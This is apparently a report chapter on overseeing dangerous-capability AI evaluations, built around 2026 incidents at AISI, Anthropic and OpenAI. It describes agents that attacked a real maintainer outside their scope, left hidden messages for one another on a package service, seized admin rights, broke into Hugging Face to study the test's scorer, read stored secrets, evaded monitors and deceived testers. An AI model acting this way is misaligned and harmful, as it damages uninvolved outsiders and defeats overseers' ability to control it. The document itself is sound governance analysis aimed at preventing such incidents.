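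AISI had made two assumptions. The first was that models with safety training would not need explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone. The second was that open internet access was an acceptable risk. The institute made that judgement with earlier, weaker models and says it did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved. Such an approval should lapse automatically. If the rules of engagement tie internet access to named model versions, a stronger model needs a new decision.

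Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without leaving the intended scope. This probably made agents more likely to go out of scope, though they also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI's general system monitoring caught it, and nobody had set up monitoring to follow the evaluation as it ran.

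AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, and published its report the next day. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, which hosts the software project. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and told the users Mythos 5 had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The models' developers had given AISI permission to use them without filters, but they had no power to waive GitHub's rules.

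GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Evaluators usually track the passwords they give to an agent, but they also need to track the accounts and keys that the agent obtains for itself, and close or revoke them after the test.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI was then able to resume most of its evaluations. Teams that want internet access now have to justify it. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate independent review.

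### When an instruction counts as a limit

Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that the AI's behaviour in the AISI case was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment", but that "it didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". A human contractor who harassed a stranger during a test could hardly argue that nobody had forbidden it, because contractors know a great deal about acceptable behaviour that no contract spells out. Evaluators can't rely on an agent to follow unwritten rules in the same way. Schneier compares these models to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way, and he doubts that better prompts can prevent this in general.

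Anthropic's prompt had a different defect. It told the model "You do not have internet access", which describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything. If the statement is also false, it can do harm, because it gives the model a reason to treat any real website it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

A model may break even a clear prohibition. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's most serious case in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from the moment before the attack and added information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although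 it would usually say, when asked directly, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The prohibition made a large difference, so it is worth writing one. But a 12% failure rate is far too high if the instruction is all that protects an outsider, and with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers point out that a developer would more often put such a rule in the prompt than in a summary, and it might work better there. The setting was also artificial, so the rate on the real internet could be higher or lower.

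Newer models seem to respect boundaries more often. Anthropic built a test with a fault that left no solution within the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic says uncertainty about its set-up makes it hard to know how worrying the lower figure is. Even if a much more obedient model failed to follow an instruction only once in 10,000 runs, a programme with 141,006 runs would have about 14 failures on average.

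Unlike a human tester, an agent has nothing to lose by ignoring a written rule. The rule still records what the evaluator permitted, which a reviewer needs to know to decide which actions were out of scope. But it counts as a limit on the test only if something other than the agent enforces it, such as a network that blocks forbidden connections or a person who ends the run. AISI (2026) similarly wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The Australian guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

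Automated monitors can also enforce a boundary, but some can be misled. When Anthropic tested several on records of its own incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably detected the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Evaluators should therefore also have a monitor that checks only where traffic is going.

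### Realistic tests and unwilling outsiders

Evaluators have a serious argument for permissive test conditions, since criminals don't work with safety filters on and the internet off. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, and that a test without it does less to reduce the risk of misuse after release. If a test makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, and outsiders could suffer far more than they would from an occasional testing accident. Schneier calls refusing to test "the stupidest thing to do", since attackers will use the models anyway.

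The company whose records a model deleted could reply that nobody asked its permission. The test gave the developer results but damaged the company's database, and the company heard from a stranger months later. It had no chance to make a backup or refuse. Public benefit doesn't usually remove the need for consent. Researchers still have to ask the first patients who try a new drug, even if the drug may help millions of people.

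Testers can weaken a model's safeguards without giving it open internet access, and the argument for realism supports the first much better than the second. Removing the filters is often unavoidable, and on a sealed network it puts no outsiders at risk. AISI allowed open internet access largely so that agents could fetch tools. It could probably have supplied the tools itself or allowed connections only to approved download sites, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Realism is no defence for the Anthropic incidents, because nobody there knew that the connection was open, so nobody had weighed realism against risk.

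Some tests need live systems, for example to find out whether a model can attack a working organisation that has its own defenders. The evaluator can then look for a volunteer, like the university in the ARTEMIS study. Volunteers take time to find, can't consent for their suppliers, and may tighten their security before the test, which makes it less realistic. But a developer that arranges volunteers in advance could run the same challenge with and without internet access to measure how much the result changes. If the difference is small, the case for open access is weak. If it is large, a named executive should accept the remaining risk to outsiders in writing, with a plan for compensating anyone the test harms.

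### New practice for high-risk tests

Anthropic's conditions of 31 August are the most detailed set to come out of the incidents. They cover every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too. By default, the test environment has no outside connection except to the model, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. The evaluator also confirms beforehand that the task has a solution and, under close human supervision, has the model try to get out of the environment. The prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. A monitor given the scope watches the whole run and ends it if the model goes outside it. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

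These conditions are more about preventing incidents than handling them. They set no deadline for telling an outsider whose system a model has entered, or for warning a contractor's other clients. A developer that copies them would need to add whom to notify and how soon.

OpenAI's plans go further on those points. On 4 August it promised to review its approach to third-party testing in the following weeks. The topics it listed resemble those in rules of engagement: scope, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions, and how to notify and escalate incidents. It also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

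Irregular has promised a white paper on safe cyber evaluations but has given no publication date. In the meantime, it plans to work with its clients to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly, which addresses the misunderstanding directly. It also wants evaluators to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered them as domains since the last check, and to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. The company has reason to hurry, since The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* counts three developers with breaches and a single vendor, and treats the episode as a supply-chain problem. A contract between one developer and one contractor does little for the contractor's other clients, so some of these rules will have to apply across the industry.

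Government guidance has so far been optional. In July, an international network of AI institutes, including those of the UK and the US, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on 23 July, two days before the runs that went wrong at AISI. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed working with companies to develop further practices that could later inform formal standards, and said the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

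The Australian guidance from November fits the incidents most closely because it focuses on tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. It recommends that organisations work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Before signing anything, a security chief could ask the test lead about these forms of misuse and the date of the last shutdown drill.

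## Oversight: how warnings and findings reach people who can act

A shutdown drill shows whether staff can stop a test once somebody has decided to stop it. Somebody must first notice that the test has gone wrong, understand the problem and have the authority to act. At OpenAI, a team noticed trouble in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face.

*Oversight* is supervision by people who do not run the programme but can question it, demand evidence and change its course. Managers run the programme by hiring testers, setting the schedule and deciding what to test next. Monitoring means collecting signals, whether through software that flags odd network traffic or an engineer who reads logs. A company can have excellent monitoring and no oversight if every alert goes to a manager who wants the test finished by Friday. At the retailer, the test lead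 manages the programme, software monitors conversations by scoring them, and the risk committee provides oversight.

The risk committee needs four things, and if it lacks any one of them it will usually approve whatever is put to it. First, it needs information, some of which has to arrive by a route that the test lead doesn't control. Otherwise the committee learns of the test lead's mistakes only if the test lead reports them. Second, it needs to understand that information, which is difficult in a security test because the testers are attacking, so almost everything in the log looks like an attack. Third, it needs time before the decision becomes hard to reverse, which it doesn't have if a 60-page report arrives on Friday for a launch on Monday. Fourth, it needs the power to refuse, or to stop the test, without the consent of the person who wants to go ahead.

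### The path of a finding

A finding is about the system under test, and a company normally has days or weeks to deal with it. The company may have only minutes to respond to a warning, which is about the test itself, for example that an agent is contacting an address outside its permitted network. Many companies have a decent procedure for handling findings but no comparable one for warnings.

Each finding first gets a severity rating, based on what an attacker could achieve and how often the attack works. Every later step depends on this rating, so people will argue about it. Lowering a rating is the easiest way to meet a deadline, so the programme should record every downgrade, the reason for it and who asked for it.

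Next, the finding gets a deadline and a single owner who has the engineers and money to fix it. Deadlines tend to slip unless missing one has an automatic consequence. A simple arrangement is to escalate overdue findings automatically, from the system owner to the security chief and then to the risk committee, so that no tester has to complain about a colleague.

When the owner reports a repair, a tester repeats the attack, and the number of runs should depend on the severity of the finding. The owner's engineers shouldn't close their own findings. If some risk remains, someone senior enough accepts it in writing or refuses it. The acceptance should have an expiry date, because the model and its attackers will change.

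A company with hundreds of findings a year can't send each of them to a committee. It might use a scale like this one, in which the times are only illustrative:

| Rating | Example | Who hears, and when | Deadline to repair or restrict | Who may accept what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent pays refunds of any size to strangers | Security chief and chief executive, within an hour | Same day | The board |
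| High | An agent shows one customer another's address | Security chief, same day | 7 days | Risk committee |
| Medium | An agent gives a staff discount code to anyone who asks twice | System owner, within two days | 30 days | Security chief |
| Low | An agent reveals its own instructions | System owner, monthly | Next release | System owner |

The committee then receives the findings that are overdue, downgraded or accepted, or that have recurred after a repair. The total number of findings closed is a poor guide, since a team can raise it by closing the easy ones.

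When a warning concerns a running test, staff have to reverse the usual order and stop the test before rating the problem. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated first and then let the test continue.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face as a chain of decisions

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it with its usual filters off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through a shared internal service. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026.

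In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on the package service, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told, if anyone. Whoever ran the training jobs could presumably have paused them, but no clear rule required staff to report such an observation to someone senior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the episode among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

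On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. On-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The responders had the information, although they don't seem to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before. It is less clear who could have stopped the run. OpenAI writes that the staff "advised" but doesn't name the person with final authority, and an adviser can easily assume that the decision belongs to somebody else. The responders may also have been reassured once they traced the alert to a hacking test, where hacking is expected. They needed a rule that the run stops unless someone can show that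 it is staying within its limits.

The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the package service unavailable, and on 5 July responders opened a security incident. They found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline the same day and rebuilt it with the known weakness fixed. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's vendor.

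By now, the leaders responsible for incident response were involved, and they had the power to stop the tests and keep them stopped. But according to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them, even though on-call staff had seen the board eight days earlier. The leaders saw only a software fault, and they repaired it. A record linking the two alerts, or a rule that a second alert about the same test must be escalated, would have given them the missing information.

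Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the agents were online again. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart or describe the evidence they asked for. If the restart depended on closing a known flaw, it may have looked routine. Anyone who had read the observations from May, June and July together would have seen that the agents kept looking for a way out, and would have wanted to know what the agents would try next.

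Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code. METR and Redwood Research later concluded that they did this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Plenty of people at OpenAI could have ended the test, but none of them knew about the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It apparently did not put a hacking evaluation with the filters off in that category.

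Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They had the authority to stop the runs and began doing so at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July and found they were investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

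Even then, stopping everything took time. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. They later identified one more version and shut it down on 29 July, which shows that an effective stop order depends on the company having a complete list of what is running.

27 June was a Saturday, 5 July and 19 July were Sundays, and the break-in began on a Saturday. Whatever formal powers senior staff had, the people who could use them quickly were those on call that weekend.

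All of this looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a company of OpenAI's size deals with many alerts and the incident report includes only the ones that mattered. Still, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its account, executives and the board's safety committee took part in the response and review after 19 July, so they seem to have had the least warning despite having the most authority.

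### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

The most important change reverses the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

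OpenAI's technical report presents its remedies under the repeated label "Changes made", but many of the verbs that follow are in the future tense. Sorted by what the company said in August and September 2026, they look like this:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| On-call staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and may end the experiment | In force |
| Staff are to pause an activity if they can't clear a critical alert within 30 minutes | In force |
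| Monitoring covers training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required; OpenAI was still extending its coverage in late August |
| Astra and similar models undergo an alignment evaluation that can block their internal use | In force by 3 September |
| Software ends a test if nobody answers the page | In development |
| Staff can halt every run of a given test or agent type across the company | In development |
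| Severity triggers define which model behaviours staff must escalate | In development |
| Written decision rights cover pausing, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting | Promised |
| A new Preparedness Framework covers training as well as deployment | Promised |

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, and earlier warning would have helped in July. But on 27 June an alert did reach people, who investigated it correctly, and the test still went on. OpenAI also needed to change the default of continuing a test after an alert like that.

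The new rule's 30-minute limit applies only to alerts that suggest a critical violation, so its effect on the June decision depends on whether the severity triggers cover suspicious activity inside the research network. If they do, the responders would have had to pause the run, since they already knew the alert was real. Otherwise, they could still have given the same advice. On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

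Written decision rights are still the biggest gap in the table. The phrase "expected to pause" leaves open what happens when a research manager objects. The 30-minute rule doesn't address the restart of 7 July, which did at least as much damage as the failure to stop in June. An auditor could ask OpenAI today for the document that names who may approve a restart.

OpenAI estimates that the wider monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The monitoring may also become less reliable. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The model's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but any misbehaviour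 the monitors miss won't trigger a stop rule that depends on an alert.

### The bodies that supervise testing

OpenAI has two main supervisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group consists of senior staff from several departments who assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, the group makes recommendations but can't stop a release on its own authority. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions.

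OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, can delay a launch until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. When OpenAI reorganised the committee as an independent board body in September 2024, it said that management would brief members on the safety evaluations for major releases. The chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named in 2024 were a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent.

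In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. There may be good reasons for confidentiality, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee uses its power to halt releases.

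Neither body's clearest powers applied to the test that went wrong. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no launch to delay. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical. A less capable prototype could therefore do serious harm in an internal test without either power applying. After the incident, the committee oversaw the investigation and received regular briefings on the new controls. For a test of this kind, it should have had a role before the restart.

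OpenAI has also reorganised the people who supply these bodies with evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. It gives two arguments for the move: analysts sit next to the engineers, and a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. That is a fair point, and something similar happened to the message board. But these analysts may face the same conflict as testers who report to a head of product, so they should be able to take a disputed rating directly to the Safety Advisory Group.

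Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and whether the company could deploy it. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

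Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 relied on internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, gave the final deployment decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, after they had seen the test results and a recommendation. Developers revise these policies often, so the current versions may differ.

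On paper, it is easier to identify who answers for a decision under Anthropic's arrangement than under a council, though councils bring in more kinds of expertise. All of these arrangements focus most on thresholds and deployment, but the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened during evaluations.

The developers can also reach opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August 2026, a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a reason to want its own answer to be right.

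### When test results changed a release

Test results began to affect OpenAI's schedule that same month. Astra performed well enough in early evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, and it imposed stricter controls on the model's development. The company halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as OpenAI's first pause in development over safety concerns.

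OpenAI also built a test based on the July incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but scrapped the release over safety concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and Reuters picked it up in a story that CNA published as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet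 the Bar'*, 2026).

Jain's two reasons were that the model showed higher levels of deception and that it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done during tasks, and that it used outside tools and services without permission. These traits had made the July incident hard to notice and contain.

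The case is more convincing because OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would have been a natural place to announce the model, was the next day. Researchers raised a problem, someone with authority listened, and the company gave up a release it had planned for the following month.

The case is weaker evidence about oversight. Gangwar's account doesn't say who made the decision, so it could have been the board's committee, the advisory group or ordinary management. It also doesn't give scores, so an outsider can't judge how far short the model fell or whether a slightly better result would have passed. The case does show that approval for one version shouldn't carry over to the next. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6 Astra's successor less than four weeks after releasing Astra, which it had described as its most aligned model to date.

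### Can a board supervise tests this fast?

Directors meet a few times a year, and most couldn't read an agent's log. On 19 July, agents reached OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert. The break-in at Hugging Face came four days after testing restarted, and many boards give directors longer than that to read the papers for a meeting. Oversight can't work if it means that directors judge each test. Sceptics would add that a board that tries will slow down useful testing, approve what it doesn't understand and take responsibility away from people who do understand it.

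Directors can set limits in advance and give others the power to stop a test, so they don't have to judge each test themselves. A board resolution for a developer could say that anyone on call may stop any test, that nobody will be penalised for a stop that proves unnecessary, and that a test which has crossed its authorisation boundary may restart only with the approval of an executive outside the programme. It could also require that the board's committee be told of any such crossing within a day. Rules of this kind would have applied to both the decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July.

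This answers the complaint about speed. The complaint about knowledge is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose sensible limits and may not anticipate what a new model will do. Before May 2026, a board would probably not have written a rule about agents leaving notes for one another in a package service. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from 2023, and that by 2026 models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described.

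A rule that pauses a test whenever staff cannot explain an alert handles unexpected behaviour better than a list of forbidden behaviours, because nobody has to predict the behaviour in advance. Its weakness is false alarms. If a developer monitors 10,000 runs a week and wrongly flags one in 100, on-call staff receive 100 false alarms a week, which would take 50 hours to review at 30 minutes each. Staff with that workload learn to clear alerts quickly and may dismiss a real one. The developer can improve the monitor or hire more staff, but both cost money that only senior management or the board can provide.

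So the board can't delegate some of this work. It has to approve the limits and any change to them, particularly a change proposed just as a model is about to exceed one. It needs at least one member, or an adviser independent of management, who can tell whether the limits make sense. Kolter is such a member of OpenAI's committee. The board also has to find out whether people use the powers it gave them, because a year without a stopped test could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to stop one. Directors can look into this without much technical knowledge by picking a few alerts that staff cleared last month and asking whoever cleared them why.

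## Independence of testers and reviewers

An engineer who tells a director why they cleared an alert is giving evidence about their own decision. The answer may be honest, but the director should also ask somebody who had no part in it. *Independence* is a tester's or reviewer's freedom from the control, incentives and information limits of the people they are checking. It has at least five parts:

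- *Reporting line.* Who can give the tester orders or dismiss them?
- *Money.* Who pays, and can they hire somebody else if they dislike the result?
- *Access to information.* Does the tester see all the records, or a selection made by the team under test?
- *Choice of scope.* Who decides which systems, dates and questions the work covers?
- *Freedom to publish.* Whom can the tester tell without asking permission?

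Few testers have all five. A university researcher who attacks a public chatbot may lack only access, because they see only what customers see. The retailer's outside firm has its own managers, but the retailer pays it, agrees the scope and restricts who reads the report. Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and rarely publish anything, but they can usually see whatever they ask for. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes internal financial auditors as typically having unrestricted access to records, people and outsourced operations.

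METR was independent of OpenAI in some ways but not others when it reviewed the company's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain (METR, 2025). OpenAI ran the tests to explore whether a malicious user could retrain the model to a dangerous level of ability. METR doesn't answer to OpenAI's managers, and its 17 recommendations reached the company's Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of the review. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of the account.

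### Testers under pressure

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied what happens to testers who lack this freedom. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked close to it. Most were university researchers or employees of technology companies, and two worked for outside testing firms.

Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before release. A serious finding at that stage means rebuilding something the company thought it had finished, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find nothing.

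One of the outside testers said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders (the "blue team") win. The other tester had attacked weather-forecasting software. His team began by generating fake disaster warnings, which entertained the leaders so much that they considered using them in a social media promotion. Then the team got into the underlying system and paused the sensors connected to it. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the leaders, now furious, ordered the attacks to stop.

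Having a separate employer did not protect either man. The boss who hinted at losing said it would avoid trouble later. Outside testers can be easier to silence than employees because a client can choose not to hire them again.

Other organisations narrowed the scope of testing so much that there was little to find. On one social media platform, a team of four checked whether a comment-writing bot used banned words, and each member monitored a different part of the list. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any of the words on such a list. An engineer at an online shopping company said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

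In several organisations, the same people attacked a system and worked on its defences. This saves time because whoever finds a flaw already understands it. But testers have less reason to look for ways around a repair they proposed themselves.

The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it can't show how often. Ren and colleagues recruited partly by asking interviewees to suggest others, who may have had similar complaints. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The most striking stories each come from one person, without the manager's account or any documents to check them against. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation, so that finding may not apply in other countries, although pressure before a launch probably does.

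### Effective challenge

US bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem in the statistical models that banks use to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. A bank that relies on a bad estimate can lose a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. NIST's Playbook uses the same phrase for the alternative to three lines of defence that it suggests for small organisations.

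Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives. One who can't follow the statistics lacks competence, and one whose objections can be ignored lacks influence.

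Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validated a model generally had no responsibility for building or using it and no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the work themselves if an independent party reviewed it critically. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly replaced that guidance through the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still includes effective challenge and describes the people who perform it as having expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It drops the annual minimum, and the regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance.

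The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. For now, an AI testing programme can borrow the idea of effective challenge, but this guidance doesn't require even banks to apply it to chatbots.

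The regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on organisational structure. This is sensible for a small bank, where a good reviewer may sit near the developer. But structure can also matter, because the testers' attack on the weather software was rigorous and still ended because they worked for people who could stop it.

### Internal audit at AI developers

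In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that a permanent internal audit function, the third of the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines, could identify practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Internal auditors would probably have been too slow to connect OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July 2026. In an audit earlier in the year, they might have noticed that staff had no clear rule on when to tell someone senior.

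Schuett also discusses the danger that an audit is only for show. Critics of external audit worry that an organisation's legitimacy depends more on being seen to have an audit than on what the audit examines, and he suggests the same could be true of internal audit. A board can test for this by asking which decision the last audit changed.

Developers may also struggle to find auditors who understand their tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes staffing the work with employees, an outside provider, or a mixture of the two, known as *co-sourcing*. Under co-sourcing, the company's own audit function keeps control of the plan, methods and reporting lines, and carries out particular audits jointly with outside specialists. For example, an in-house auditor could check who approved a test while an outside specialist examined whether the network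 was closed.

Effective challenge and internal audit would each have helped with some of the problems that Ren and colleagues describe:

| Problem | What effective challenge could do | What internal audit could do | What neither would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing starts after the product is built | Bring in critics while the design is still cheap to change | Tell the board that late testing is a pattern across products | The pressure of a launch date |
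| Leaders stop a successful attack | Give the challenge to someone with enough standing to resist | Hear the testers' complaint and take it to the board | A client that stops hiring testers who embarrass it |
| Tests cover only a list of banned words | Point out harms that no word list would catch | Report how little the tests cover | Regulators who look only at the list |
| Attackers also build the defences | Have someone with no stake in the defences review the tests | Identify the conflict between the roles | A shortage of qualified people |

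Influence may be the hardest of the three conditions to meet. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. One research institute's red team consisted of four part-time interns. Telling these testers to challenge more effectively would achieve little unless someone senior had to respond to them.

Internal audit can also miss problems. Auditors who only check whether staff follow the company's rules could approve the keyword tests, because the testers were doing what their managers had asked. The client's auditors might also never hear from an outside tester whose work the client had stopped, unless the contract gave the tester a right to contact them.

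### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI invited researchers from two other organisations to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, worked at its offices for six days over three visits, and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

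| Part of independence | What the investigators had | What OpenAI controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Employers outside OpenAI | The invitation, including both return visits |
| Money | No fee, under METR's standard policy | Free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers | The supply of records; the main model was off limits |
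| Scope | Seven agreed questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed | The period, 26 June to 13 July; OpenAI also asked for the seventh question |
| Publication | The right to describe their terms and say whether important information was missing | The right to remove anything that was not public |

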